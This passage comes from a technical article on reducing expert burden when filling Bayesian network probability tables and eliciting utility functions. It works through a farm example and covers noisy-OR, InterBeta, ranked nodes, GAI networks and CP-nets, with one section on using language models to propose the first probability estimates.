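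The formula requires each cause to succeed or fail independently of the others. Das, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, cites Judea Pearl's example of an alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. Independence is easy to accept in this case because the two causes have so little to do with each other. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, cite a study of noisy-MAX, a version of the formula for effects with more than two levels. In two of the three networks examined, noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables well.

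Noisy-OR fails when causes reinforce each other. Suppose drought alone and aphids alone each kill a plant with probability 0.1, but together they kill it with probability 0.9 because drought weakens the plant's resistance to aphids. The formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Noisy-OR also cannot represent a parent that protects the plant, such as irrigation, because adding a cause never lowers the probability of death.

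In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025), Drury, Barons and Smith argue that independence is usually too strong an assumption for complex systems. They propose grouping the causes that interact and assuming independence only between groups. Drought and aphids would share a small table, which includes the 0.9 probability that together they kill a plant, and frost would remain separate. If frost kills a plant with probability 0.5, the probability that a plant exposed to all three dies is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The agronomist supplies four probabilities, three for the pair and one for frost, instead of the full table's eight.

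### Averaging the rows an expert can picture

Noisy-OR requires each cause to have a state that means "absent". It does not suit the yield table, because every season has some kind of soil and rainfall. Das's weighted-sum algorithm does not have this requirement, and it addresses the problem that experts find some rows of a table almost impossible to picture.

Das's example is a small company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and managers' expertise. Each factor has five levels, so the table has 125 rows. One row describes a company with very high morale, very little training and incompetent managers. Few experts have come across such a company, so most would have to work out how it could exist before judging its efficiency.

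The facilitator therefore asks only about compatible combinations. For each level of each parent, the expert says which levels of the other parents are most likely to accompany it, then gives the child's probabilities for that combination. This takes at most 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 rows. If very low morale goes with very low training and expertise, low with low, and so on, it takes only five. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights sum to one. The remaining rows are weighted averages:

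p(x | y₁, …, yₙ) = w₁ · p(x | C₁) + … + wₙ · p(x | Cₙ),

where C₁ is the combination compatible with the first parent's level, C₂ the one compatible with the second's, and so on.

Suppose morale has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each. The expert gives very high efficiency a probability of 0.8 when all three parents are very high, and 0.005 when all three are very low. For the odd company, the probability of very high efficiency is

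0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.4025.

The probability of very low efficiency is also 0.4025, while that of average efficiency is only 0.03. Das considers two peaks appropriate for such a confusing situation. Two peaks would be right if companies like this either flourished or collapsed, but many experts would probably expect a company with mixed strengths to be mediocre. The facilitator can show the expert the completed row and ask whether it matches their judgment.

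Das did not test the algorithm against complete tables, arguing that they rarely exist. The argument for the algorithm is that its weighted averages copy what experts would do themselves, starting from rows they know and adjusting. This is a weak argument for accuracy, because starting from a known value and adjusting also produces anchoring bias.

### Ranked nodes

The remaining methods rely on the expert ranking each parent's states by their effect on the child. On the farm, poor, fair and good soil are already in order, and so are many, some and few pests. The rainfall states need reordering because normal rain is best for the crop. If low rain does more harm than heavy rain, the order from worst to best is low, heavy, normal. If heavy rain is worse than low rain on clay but better on sand, no single order is right, so none of these methods fits.

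The ranked nodes method places each variable on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each of its states an equal share of the scale. With three states, the middles of the shares are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. For good soil, normal rain and many pests, a simplified version of the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the parents' positions. With equal weights, this gives (5/6 + 5/6 + 1/6) / 3 ≈ 0.61.
2. Draw a bell curve centred on 0.61 and cut it off at 0 and 1. The expert or the analyst chooses its variance, say 0.05.
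3. Measure the share of the area over each third of the scale. This gives 0.11 for low yield, 0.51 for medium and 0.38 for high.

The full method also allows each parent to lie anywhere within its share of the scale, not only in the middle.

A weighted minimum can replace the average. It gives the worst parent the most influence, so it suits a crop that fails whenever one condition is bad. In the example, it could lower the centre from 0.61 towards 0.17. A weighted maximum gives the best parent the most influence. The whole yield table then depends on the choice of function, three weights and a variance.

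But few experts have a feeling for the variance of a truncated bell curve. They have to find the settings by trial and error, which Blomaard and colleagues consider one of the method's main flaws. Blomaard and colleagues propose asking experts for some complete rows instead and having a computer find the settings that best fit those rows. For three parents, this takes eight rows: the best, the worst, and the six in which one parent is at the opposite extreme from the other two.

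### InterBeta and functional interpolation

With InterBeta, the expert needs to describe only the best and worst rows. The method represents each row by a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Raising α moves the curve towards 1, and raising β moves it towards 0. As with ranked nodes, the areas under the curve over the three thirds of the scale are the probabilities of low, medium and high yield.

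Suppose Beta(1, 4) represents the worst row and Beta(4, 1) the best. These are also the method's default curves, for use when nobody has described the two rows. To fill in the row for good soil, normal rain and many pests, the computer first gives it a weight W. Each parent scores 1 in its best state and 0 in its worst, so with equal influence the weight is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The row's curve lies two thirds of the way from the worst to the best:

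α = 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3

β = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

The areas under Beta(3, 2) are about 0.11 for low yield, 0.48 for medium and 0.41 for high. The same calculation gives every row in which each parent is at its best or worst:

| Parents at their best | W | Curve | Low yield | Medium yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | Beta(1, 4) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| one | 1/3 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
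| two | 2/3 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| three | 1 | Beta(4, 1) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

A parent in its middle state scores 0.5, so the other rows fall in between.

An agronomist who judged the row with many pests directly might give probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. That is a much worse harvest than InterBeta predicts, which suggests that pests matter more than soil or rainfall, so the agronomist can give pests a larger weight. If pests have a weight of 2/3 and the other two parents have 1/6 each, the row's weight falls to 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the probabilities become 0.41, 0.48 and 0.11. These are too pessimistic, so the right weight for pests is between 1/3 and 2/3.

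Experts can refine the method further by scoring each state of each parent, or by giving every row its own weight. Unless they weight the rows separately, a given change in one parent shifts α and β by the same amounts whatever the states of the other parents. An additive utility function is similar, in that each attribute's contribution doesn't depend on the other attributes.

Functional interpolation drops this restriction at the extremes. The expert describes one row for every combination of best and worst states, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows for the farm. The computer fits a curve to each and interpolates the other 19. If the curve for normal rain and few pests is Beta(4, 1) on good soil and Beta(2, 3) on poor soil, then the curve for fair soil is halfway between, Beta(3, 2). Since the expert judges "low rain and many pests" directly, the table can show that the two together do more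 harm than the sum of their separate effects. But the number of rows the expert must describe doubles with each parent, so six parents need 64.

| Method | What the agronomist gives for the yield table | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Growing conditions node | 36 probabilities | pests do the same damage whatever made the conditions poor |
| Weighted sum | 3 to 9 rows and 3 weights | unfamiliar rows are mixtures of familiar ones |
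| Ranked nodes | a function, 3 weights and a variance | one function and one variance suit every row |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 2 rows and 3 weights | each parent has a fixed effect |
| Functional interpolation | 8 rows | middle states lie evenly between the extremes |

### Rebuilding tables that experts had already completed

Blomaard and colleagues tested InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation on 34 tables that experts had filled in completely. Sixteen came from a network about the survival of polar bears. Seven were versions of one table on household food security in Victoria, Australia, and eleven were versions of one table on honey bees in the UK. Each version came from an individual expert or from an average of the experts' answers. The test therefore covers only 18 different nodes.

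They measured accuracy in two ways. One was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single row is

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ),

where the p's are the experts' probabilities, the q's are the rebuilt ones and s is the number of states. It is zero when the two rows match. For the agronomist's 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 and InterBeta's 0.11, 0.48 and 0.41, it is about 0.15. Blomaard and colleagues averaged the divergence over all the rows of a table. The other measure was the percentage of rows in which the same state was the most probable. The two farm rows agree by this measure, because medium yield comes first in both.

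The largest table was for a polar-bear node called Ice, which has 72 rows of four probabilities, or 288 entries:

| Method | Numbers needed | Average divergence | Same most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, two rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 70.8% |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76.4% |
| InterBeta with state weights | 18 | 0.12 | 73.6% |
| InterBeta with row weights | 78 | 0.03 | 81.9% |
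| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 56.9% |
| Ranked nodes, settings found from eight rows | 32 | 0.28 | 54.2% |
| Functional interpolation (beta curves) | 32 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

Adding three parent weights cut InterBeta's divergence by about 41%, while scoring every state brought little further improvement. Blomaard and colleagues recommend the version with parent weights, which needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table. Adding a row from the middle of the table did not help, and with equal parent weights it raised the divergence from 0.23 to 1.03.

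InterBeta compares less well with the other methods across the full set of tables than it does on the Ice table, however. Functional interpolation with beta curves was more accurate than InterBeta with parent weights on 31 of the 34 tables. The comparison is unfair for the 11 honey-bee tables, because their parents have only two states each and functional interpolation then requires the expert to supply every row. But functional interpolation was also more accurate on 20 of the other 23. Ranked nodes, which did worst on the Ice table, beat InterBeta with parent weights on 9 of the 16 polar-bear tables. The small number of questions is therefore a stronger reason to use InterBeta than its accuracy.

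The results are also a best case, because a computer chose the weights and curves instead of an expert. It searched for the ones that brought each rebuilt table as close as possible to the complete table, which a facilitator would not have. For InterBeta with row weights, Blomaard and colleagues assumed that an expert could judge each weight to two decimal places, which seems optimistic for a table with 70 weights. They also counted every number as equally hard to give, although a variance is probably harder to judge than a probability.

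However, the complete tables were themselves only judgements. An expert filling in 288 entries may be careless by the end, so Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a table built from a few careful answers could sometimes be closer to the truth. Their test cannot show whether this happens.

### Dominant parents and interacting parents

In the food security table, one parent, household income, mattered far more than physical access to food or its availability. InterBeta's average divergence from the experts' averaged table was 0.18 with equal weights and 0.03 with parent weights. A facilitator who suspects that one parent dominates should therefore ask for weights even if time is short.

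Adjusting the weights cannot account for an interaction between causes. For example, a crop might withstand either low rain or many pests, but not both. If pests have a small weight, the table underestimates the damage they do in a dry year, and if they have a large one, it exaggerates the damage in a normal year. Functional interpolation can capture this interaction, which may be why it did better on so many tables. Blomaard and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of five methods, in which functional interpolation handled strong influences and uncertainty best but required more from the experts.

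Experts may also never have seen a case that matches the best or worst row. An agronomist may know many farms with poor soil but none that had poor soil, drought and an aphid outbreak in the same year. Blomaard and colleagues propose a variant called ExtraBeta, in which the expert chooses one good row and one bad row from experience, and the computer extends the pattern in both directions. Many pairs of rows worked about as well as the best and worst rows, and some worked better. Accuracy generally improved as the two rows got further apart. If one parent dominates, it should be at its best in the good row and at its worst in the bad one.

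### A test on health records

Drury and colleagues compared methods that simplify the graph, using the network of cardiovascular risk built from health records. They chose the table for anxiety, which has 24 rows and four parents: depression, high blood pressure, sex and length of sleep. Because anxiety has only two states, the error in a row is simply the difference between the true and the approximate probability. They added up the errors over the 24 rows, and dividing by 24 gives the average:

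| Method | Probabilities needed | Total error | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one parent | 12 | 0.649 | 0.027 |
| Group two parents | 8 | 0.507 | 0.021 |
| Combine all parents by one fixed rule | 2 | 1.269 | 0.053 |
| Independent causes | 9 | 0.552 | 0.023 |
| Independent groups of causes | 14 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Grouping two parents was slightly more accurate than treating all the causes as independent, and needed one fewer probability. The model with independent groups was the most accurate but reduced the number of probabilities needed the least. Anxiety was rare in many rows, so an average error of two percentage points is large relative to the probabilities there.

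As in the test by Blomaard and colleagues, a computer with access to the true table found the best version of each method, choosing both the structure and the probabilities. The best pair to group was high blood pressure and sleeping more than nine hours, and the best parent to remove was depression. An expert would probably not have thought of that pair, and might well have considered depression the most important parent to keep. For the single fixed rule, there were more than eight million ways to divide the rows into two groups. A facilitator who has to find the structure through conversation should therefore expect larger errors than these.

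Drury and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest changes. They would first remove any parent with very little influence, then look for natural groups, then consider independent causes, and allow for interactions only if independence proves too restrictive. They advise against a single fixed rule unless the system is almost deterministic. The facilitator can choose a different method for each node and combine methods, for example by using InterBeta to fill a table that is still large after grouping.

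### A test with experts' own answers

Working with a software laboratory in Brazil, Perkusich and colleagues compared the weighted-sum algorithm with ranked nodes on two networks, one for choosing product features and the other for choosing screen designs. Two members of staff supplied the answers for each network. Both methods used the same graph, and the output was the value of an option, which could be low, medium or high.

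The first test used 15 imaginary cases for which the experts had said what value they expected. With the weighted-sum tables, the most probable value matched their expectation in all 7 feature cases and 6 of the 8 design cases. With ranked nodes, it matched in 4 feature cases and 4 design cases. These figures measure agreement with the experts, since nobody knew the true value of an imaginary option.

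The second test used options that staff had discussed in past meetings. Both methods put the chosen options at or near the top, but often for very different reasons. For one rejected design, the weighted-sum tables gave a 77% chance of low value and a 20% chance of high value, while ranked nodes gave an 89% chance of high value and no chance of low. If low, medium and high value had utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, that design's expected utility would be

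0.03 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.215

with the first set of tables and

0.11 × 0.5 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.945

with the second. Two methods can therefore agree on the best option and still give another option very different expected utilities. This would matter if the best option became unavailable, or if the organisation had to decide whether a design was worth its cost.

The study cannot show that the weighted-sum formula itself is better, because the elicitation procedures also differed. A facilitator sat with the experts for the weighted-sum method. For ranked nodes, the experts filled in spreadsheets remotely, and specialists then chose the function and searched for the weights. The weighted-sum sessions took 93 minutes for six tables and 41 minutes for four, but there are no comparable times for ranked nodes. Perkusich and colleagues recommend first trying a method on a few typical tables to see whether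 the experts understand the questions, and checking the complete distributions if the probabilities will later be combined with utilities. On the farm, the most useful rows to show the agronomist would be those with conflicting parents, such as good soil with low rain and many pests, because the methods differ most there.

### Language models as a source of first answers

A language model can also propose the entries. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, gave several models the graphs of 80 published networks and asked for every row of every table. Most models' answers were closer to the published probabilities than equal probabilities were. This is a weak test, and some models may have seen the published networks in training. The answers were more useful when combined with data. If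 a model gives high yield a probability of 0.7, an analyst can count this as 7 high yields in 10 imaginary seasons. If 2 of 5 real seasons then bring a high yield, the combined estimate is (7 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.6. Such mixtures did better than both the models' answers alone and mixtures that started from equal probabilities, with the largest gains when there were only 3 to 30 records. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Nafar and colleagues advise treating the answers as initial estimates where safety is at stake. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the user draws the graph, describes the nodes and reviews the tables that the model fills in. An agronomist could review a proposed yield table this way, but only the farmer can say whether a proposed utility is right.

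## Building a large utility function from a few answers

Independence can reduce the number of free utilities below the farmer's 25, just as missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities in a Bayesian network. This works when attributes do not affect each other's value. For example, if better soil is worth as much to the farmer after a good year as after a poor one, the facilitator only has to ask about it once.

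Take the eight outcomes in which each attribute is at its best or worst level. Suppose the farmer's utilities, which the facilitator does not yet know, are these:

| Workload | Income | Worse soil | Better soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | low | 0 | 0.2 |
| heavy | high | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| light | low | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| light | high | 0.7 | 1 |

This farmer values a high income and better soil more when a light workload leaves time to enjoy them. A high income adds 0.3 to the utility when work is heavy and 0.5 when it is light, while better soil adds 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. But for a given workload, income and soil health do not affect each other's value.

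### Additive independence

Under additive independence, the utility function is a sum of one term per attribute:

u = f(income) + g(workload) + h(soil health).

Each term has three values, one per level. Setting each term to 0 at its worst level leaves six values. The three values for the best levels must add up to 1, so only five are free.

The facilitator can test this condition with lotteries. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, a 1995 paper later put online, describe a person who gives a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. They compare two lotteries:

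- a 1/4 chance of each outcome, with expected utility (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2
- an even chance of both or neither, with expected utility (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5

Both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. If utility were a sum of a health term and a wealth term, only those chances would matter, and the lotteries would be equally good. This person prefers the second, so health and wealth are not additively independent.

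On the farm, the facilitator could keep the soil "worse" and offer these two lotteries:

- an even chance of high income with light work, or low income with heavy work
- an even chance of high income with heavy work, or low income with light work

The first has an expected utility of (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35 and the second (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25. The farmer prefers the first, so the five-number function is wrong for this farmer.

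### Interaction through a third attribute

A weaker condition may still hold. Income and soil health are conditionally additively independent if they pass the lottery test whenever the workload is fixed. With light work, the facilitator compares an even chance of the best or worst levels of both attributes with an even chance of one good level and one bad:

- high income and better soil, or low income and worse soil: (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6
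- high income and worse soil, or low income and better soil: (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6

With heavy work, both lotteries come to 0.25. If the farmer is also indifferent in the cases that involve middle levels, income and soil health interact only through workload. The utility function then has two terms,

u = f(income, workload) + g(workload, soil health),

and 13 free numbers.

Testing every case would defeat the purpose, because each indifference removes one free number. A complete check therefore takes 12 comparisons, as many as the numbers it saves (20 for additive independence). Saying whether two lotteries are equally good is easier than giving a probability, but a facilitator will normally test a few cases and assume the rest. Bacchus and Grove suggest that people are fairly good at judging whether one thing is relevant to another, though they report no experiments. So it seems sensible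 to first ask the farmer in plain words whether good soil would matter less after a profitable year, and then check the answer with two or three lotteries.

The lotteries can also mislead. Suppose the farmer treats an even chance of the better outcome as 0.42. With light work, the first lottery is then worth 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54 and the second 0.42 × 0.7 + 0.58 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58. The farmer prefers the second, and the facilitator wrongly infers an interaction. Asking why may help, because an answer like "I don't want to risk a terrible year" suggests caution about risk rather than a link between income and soil.

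Bacchus and Grove represent these conditions in a graph whose nodes are attributes. Lines without arrowheads join attributes that interact directly. The farm's graph is a chain that joins income to workload and workload to soil health. To find the terms of the utility function, the analyst looks for the largest groups in which every attribute is joined to every other. Here the groups are income with workload, and workload with soil health.

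### Generalized additive independence

Both conditions are special cases of generalized additive independence (GAI), under which a utility function is a sum of terms over small groups of attributes that may overlap. The economist Peter Fishburn introduced it in 1967 under another name. GAI requires the respondent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities for the combinations of levels within every group.

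For three attributes in a chain, Fishburn's result gives a formula that uses only the utilities of complete outcomes. Choose a default level for each attribute and write it as 0. Then

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, 0) + u(0, x₂, x₃) − u(0, x₂, 0).

This follows from writing each utility on the right as a sum of two terms:

- u(x₁, x₂, 0) = f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, 0)
- u(0, x₂, x₃) = f(0, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃)
- u(0, x₂, 0) = f(0, x₂) + g(x₂, 0)

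Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃), which is the utility of the full outcome.

On the farm, let the defaults be low income, heavy work and worse soil. To find the utility of high income, light work and better soil, the facilitator needs three numbers:

- high income, light work, worse soil: 0.7
- low income, light work, better soil: 0.5
- low income, light work, worse soil: 0.2

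The formula gives this outcome a utility of 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1. The utility has to be 1 because this is the best outcome, so the sum also checks the farmer's answers.

The count of 13 comes from the same formula. Of the 27 outcomes, 15 have low income, worse soil or both, and the formula gives the utilities of the other 12. One of the 15 is the worst outcome, which has a utility of 0, and requiring the best outcome to have a utility of 1 determines another, leaving 13.

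The chain reduces the count more when there are more attributes. Suppose the farmer also cares about wildlife and scenery, each with three levels, and the chain runs from income to workload, soil health, wildlife and scenery. The full table has 241 free numbers, but the chain has 25, as many as a full table for three attributes.

Some GAI functions do not show up in Bacchus and Grove's graph. If every pair of the farm's attributes interacts, but the three have no further joint effect, the function is a sum of three two-attribute terms and has 17 free numbers. The graph is then a triangle, which looks the same as no structure. To test this condition, the farmer would have to compare lotteries with four outcomes each, such as these, in which every outcome has a 1/4 chance:

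| First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|
| high income, light work, better soil | high income, light work, worse soil |
| high income, heavy work, worse soil | high income, heavy work, better soil |
| low income, light work, worse soil | low income, light work, better soil |
| low income, heavy work, better soil | low income, heavy work, worse soil |

Every pair of levels has the same chance in both lotteries, but few people could see that or say confidently that they were indifferent between them. Bacchus and Grove think it is probably unreasonable to look for GAI directly, and they expect analysts to keep relying on the simpler conditions.

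In an influence diagram, each term gets its own diamond. The farm's single diamond becomes two, one with arrows from income and workload and the other with arrows from workload and soil health. The software can calculate the expected value of each term separately and add the results, so it does not have to list all 27 outcomes. This makes it tempting to split the utility function without asking the respondent. Bacchus and Grove observe that earlier work on influence diagrams generally assumed such sums without justifying them, and Bielza and colleagues insist on verifying the independence conditions first.

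### Why a term is harder to elicit than a CPT entry

The meaning of each CPT entry doesn't depend on what the network's other tables contain, so the agronomist can supply the entry without thinking about the rest of the model.

The terms of a GAI function have no such fixed meaning. The best outcome's utility of 1 can split into 0.7 for income and workload and 0.3 for workload and soil health. It can equally well split into 0.5 and 0.5. The 0.2 that comes from light work alone belongs to an attribute that both terms share, so the analyst may put it in either. In general, any function h(x₂) can move from one term to the other:

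u = [f(x₁, x₂) + h(x₂)] + [g(x₂, x₃) − h(x₂)].

The total is the same for every outcome, and so are all the respondent's preferences.

The shift can even reverse the order of the values within a term. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), a 2005 paper later put online, gives an example in which the first term is 10 for one combination and 5 for another. The shift subtracts 5 from the first value and adds 5 to the second, making them 5 and 10. A facilitator therefore cannot ask, "How good are high income and light work, leaving soil aside?" and enter the answer as the first term.

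Asking about one attribute at a time also fails, because the answers can depend on the levels of other attributes. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, give an example in which an attribute has a best, a middle and a worst level. They consider a gamble between the best and worst levels, and calculate the probability of the best that makes the gamble as good as getting the middle level for certain. This probability is 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on the level of a neighbouring attribute. The order of the three levels never changes, so a respondent can truthfully say "more is always better" without giving enough information to determine the probability. The differences are small here, but can be much larger in other GAI functions.

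### GAI networks

Gonzales and Perny deal with both problems by asking only about complete outcomes and by fixing in advance where the shared value goes. Their GAI network is a graph whose nodes are groups of attributes, with each link labelled by the attributes that the groups share. On the farm, the group "income and workload" connects to the group "workload and soil health", and the label on the link is "workload". The order of the questions comes from the network:

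1. Choose a reference outcome, such as low income, heavy work and worse soil, and give it a utility of 0.
2. Start with a group at the edge of the network, here income and workload. Keep the workload heavy and the soil worse, and ask gamble questions that compare the three incomes.
3. Change the workload to moderate, then to light. Each time, find the utility of the change in workload itself, then compare the incomes again.
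4. Set this group aside and move to the next one, treating its values in the same way. The last group gets whatever value remains.

By convention, the first term is 0 whenever income is low. Light work with low income and worse soil has a utility of 0.2, so the second term supplies all of it. The first term for high income and light work is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

Each question describes complete outcomes, but most attributes are the same in all of them, so the farmer can concentrate on the ones that differ. Gonzales and Perny expect this to keep the questions simple, but did not test the questions on people.

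The method works best when the network has no loops. Suppose four attributes form a ring, and each interacts with the two beside it. Every interacting pair then overlaps two others, so there is no pair at the edge where the facilitator can start. The analyst can break the loop by merging the four pairs into two groups of three attributes, using a technique that also helps software calculate probabilities in Bayesian networks. With three levels per attribute, the ring has 23 free numbers, the merged version has 43, and an unstructured table has 79. The analyst can skip some of the extra questions by calculating their answers from earlier ones. Gonzales and Perny consider it unrealistic to elicit terms with more than three attributes.

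### Local gambles, then a common scale

Complete outcomes become harder to compare as the number of attributes grows. In a later paper, Braziunas and Boutilier cite research suggesting that most people can compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes. Their 2005 procedure therefore asks mostly local questions, which mention only one group of attributes and its neighbours, the attributes outside the group that share a term with any attribute in it. As long as the neighbours stay at their default levels, the remaining attributes cannot affect the answer.

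In the five-attribute version of the farm, a local question about income and workload might be:

"Suppose the soil is worse at the end of the season. Would you rather have a medium income with moderate work for certain, or a 60% chance of a high income with light work and a 40% chance of a low income with heavy work? Everything else about the farm is the same either way."

The question fixes soil health because it is a neighbour. The farmer need not think about wildlife and scenery, which are not neighbours. The best combination in the group has a local value of 1 and the worst has 0, so if the farmer is indifferent at 60%, medium income with moderate work has a local value of 0.6.

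Local values from different groups are on different scales. To put them on one scale, the facilitator needs the utility of two complete outcomes for each group, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, and everything else at default. If the default outcome is also the worst possible outcome, one question per group is enough. The original three-attribute farm has two groups and needs two such questions:

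- high income, light work, worse soil: 0.7
- low income, light work, better soil: 0.5

The facilitator can now calculate the utility of medium income, moderate work and unchanged soil. Suppose that, with income low, moderate work has a local value of 0.5 with unchanged soil and 0.2 with worse soil. Then

u = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

The subtraction removes the value of moderate work from the second term, because the first already includes it.

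For this farm, the procedure takes seven local questions for each group and two about complete outcomes. These 16 questions are three more than the 13 free numbers require, and the extra ones provide checks. For example, low income with light work and worse soil appears in both groups. Its local value should be 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 in the first and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 in the second. If the farmer's answers imply utilities of 0.2 and 0.3 for the same outcome, at least one answer needs rechecking.

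The answers to the few questions about complete outcomes have a large effect on the utility function. If the farmer answers 0.8 instead of 0.7, every value in the first group rises by a seventh. These questions are ordinary standard gambles with a certain option, so they are subject to the usual distortions, and they also require the farmer to consider every attribute at once. CPTs need no equivalent step, because each row sums to one without reference to any other table. Different experts can fill in different tables, but the respondent has to make the comparisons between groups of attributes.

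In simulations, local questions alone can remove most of the possible loss from accepting a recommendation. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) tested them on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, a 2007 paper later put online. The utility function had 13 groups and 378 numbers. A computer chose each question for its likely effect on the recommendation. The most a customer could lose by accepting the recommended car fell from 0.30 to 0.05 after fewer than 40 yes-or-no questions with most of the strategies, including some that used only local questions. It fell to zero only with strategies that also included questions about complete outcomes.

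The customers in this test were simulated, and the computer already had the right groups. Braziunas and Boutilier left finding the groups and experimenting with people to future work. Structure also doesn't always save many numbers. In a second test, customers chose from 186 apartments, and the GAI function had 156 numbers, almost one per apartment. The main advantage there was that local questions were simpler.

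### Starting from "all else equal"

Many people would rather say what they prefer than how much they prefer it. A CP-net, short for "ceteris paribus network", is built from statements of what they prefer. *CP-nets* (2011) notes its resemblance to a Bayesian network. Each node is an attribute, and an arrow from one attribute to another means that the preferred level of the second may depend on the level of the first. Each node's table ranks the attribute's levels for every combination of its parents' levels, where a CPT would give probabilities.

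Suppose a diner makes three statements:

- All else equal, I prefer fish to stew.
- With fish, I prefer white wine to red.
- With stew, I prefer red wine to white.

The network has one arrow, from the main course to the wine. The best meal is easy to find by choosing the preferred course and then the preferred wine for that course. Here the statements also rank all four meals, from best to worst: fish with white wine, fish with red, stew with red, and stew with white. But in larger networks, comparing two outcomes can be very hard. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) cites a proof that one type of question about CP-nets is NP-hard even when the network has no cycles, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case.

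The facilitator would learn little from a CP-net for the farm. The farmer always prefers more income, less work and better soil, so the facilitator knows all three orderings before the interview begins. These orderings do not show whether the farmer prefers high income with heavy work to medium income with light work. Like any ranking, they are also not enough to decide a risky choice such as whether to spray.

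UCP-nets add the missing numbers. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, a 2001 paper later put online, give each node a table of utilities for its levels, given its parents' levels, and add up one entry from each table. For the meal, the numbers might be:

| | Course term | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| stew | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Fish with white wine has a utility of 10 + 3 = 13, fish with red has 10, stew with red has 6, and stew with white has 4.

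A UCP-net is therefore a GAI function whose numbers must agree with the "all else equal" statements. Switching from fish to stew lowers the course term by 6 and raises the wine term by at most 2, with red wine, so the diner prefers fish whatever the wine. If the course term for stew were 9 instead of 4, stew with red wine would have a utility of 11 and fish with red wine only 10, which would contradict the first statement. In every UCP-net, changing a parent to a worse level must lower the parent's term by at least as much as it can raise the children's terms in total.

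Some reasonable preferences break this rule. Gonzales and Perny describe a diner who ranks stew with red wine first, then fish with white, stew with white, and fish with red. The better wine depends on the course and the better course depends on the wine, so each would have to be the other's parent, creating a cycle. Boutilier and colleagues can avoid the cycle by merging course and wine into a single attribute with four values. But suppose the diner also chooses dessert based on the course. With two courses, two wines and two desserts, the merged network has six free numbers, as many as the full table. A GAI function with one term for course and wine and another for course and dessert has only four.

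For elicitation, Boutilier and colleagues rescale each row so that its worst level scores 0 and its best scores 1, then give the row a weight. With fish, white wine scores 1 and the row's weight is 3, while with stew, red wine scores 1 and the weight is 2. In general, a row also has a constant to add. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to supply the graph and the scores without much trouble, and would then ask about the weights only until one action is clearly good enough. Users could plausibly supply orderings this easily, but scoring the middle levels of a row requires local gambles, and they did not test the procedure on people.

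### Counterparts of the CPT shortcuts

Several methods for filling a CPT from a few rows closely resemble forms of utility function. An additive utility function with one weight per attribute works like InterBeta with one weight per parent, but it requires fewer judgments. The agronomist has to describe the two extreme rows for InterBeta, whereas the two extreme utilities are 1 and 0 by convention. A utility is also a single number, while a CPT row is a whole distribution, so nobody has to judge a spread like the variance in the ranked nodes method. If the facilitator puts each middle level halfway between the extremes, as InterBeta does by default, they only have to elicit two of the three weights. Asking about the middle levels brings the total back to five.

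The relative of functional interpolation is the multilinear utility function. The farmer gives utilities for the outcomes in which every attribute is at its best or worst, and says how far up each middle level lies. The function then interpolates the rest. Suppose medium income is 0.6 of the way from low to high. With light work and better soil, where low income has a utility of 0.5 and high income 1, medium income has a utility of

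0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Two of the eight extreme outcomes are already fixed, so the farm's utility function needs 6 + 3 = 9 numbers. If income and soil health also interact only through workload, it needs 7.

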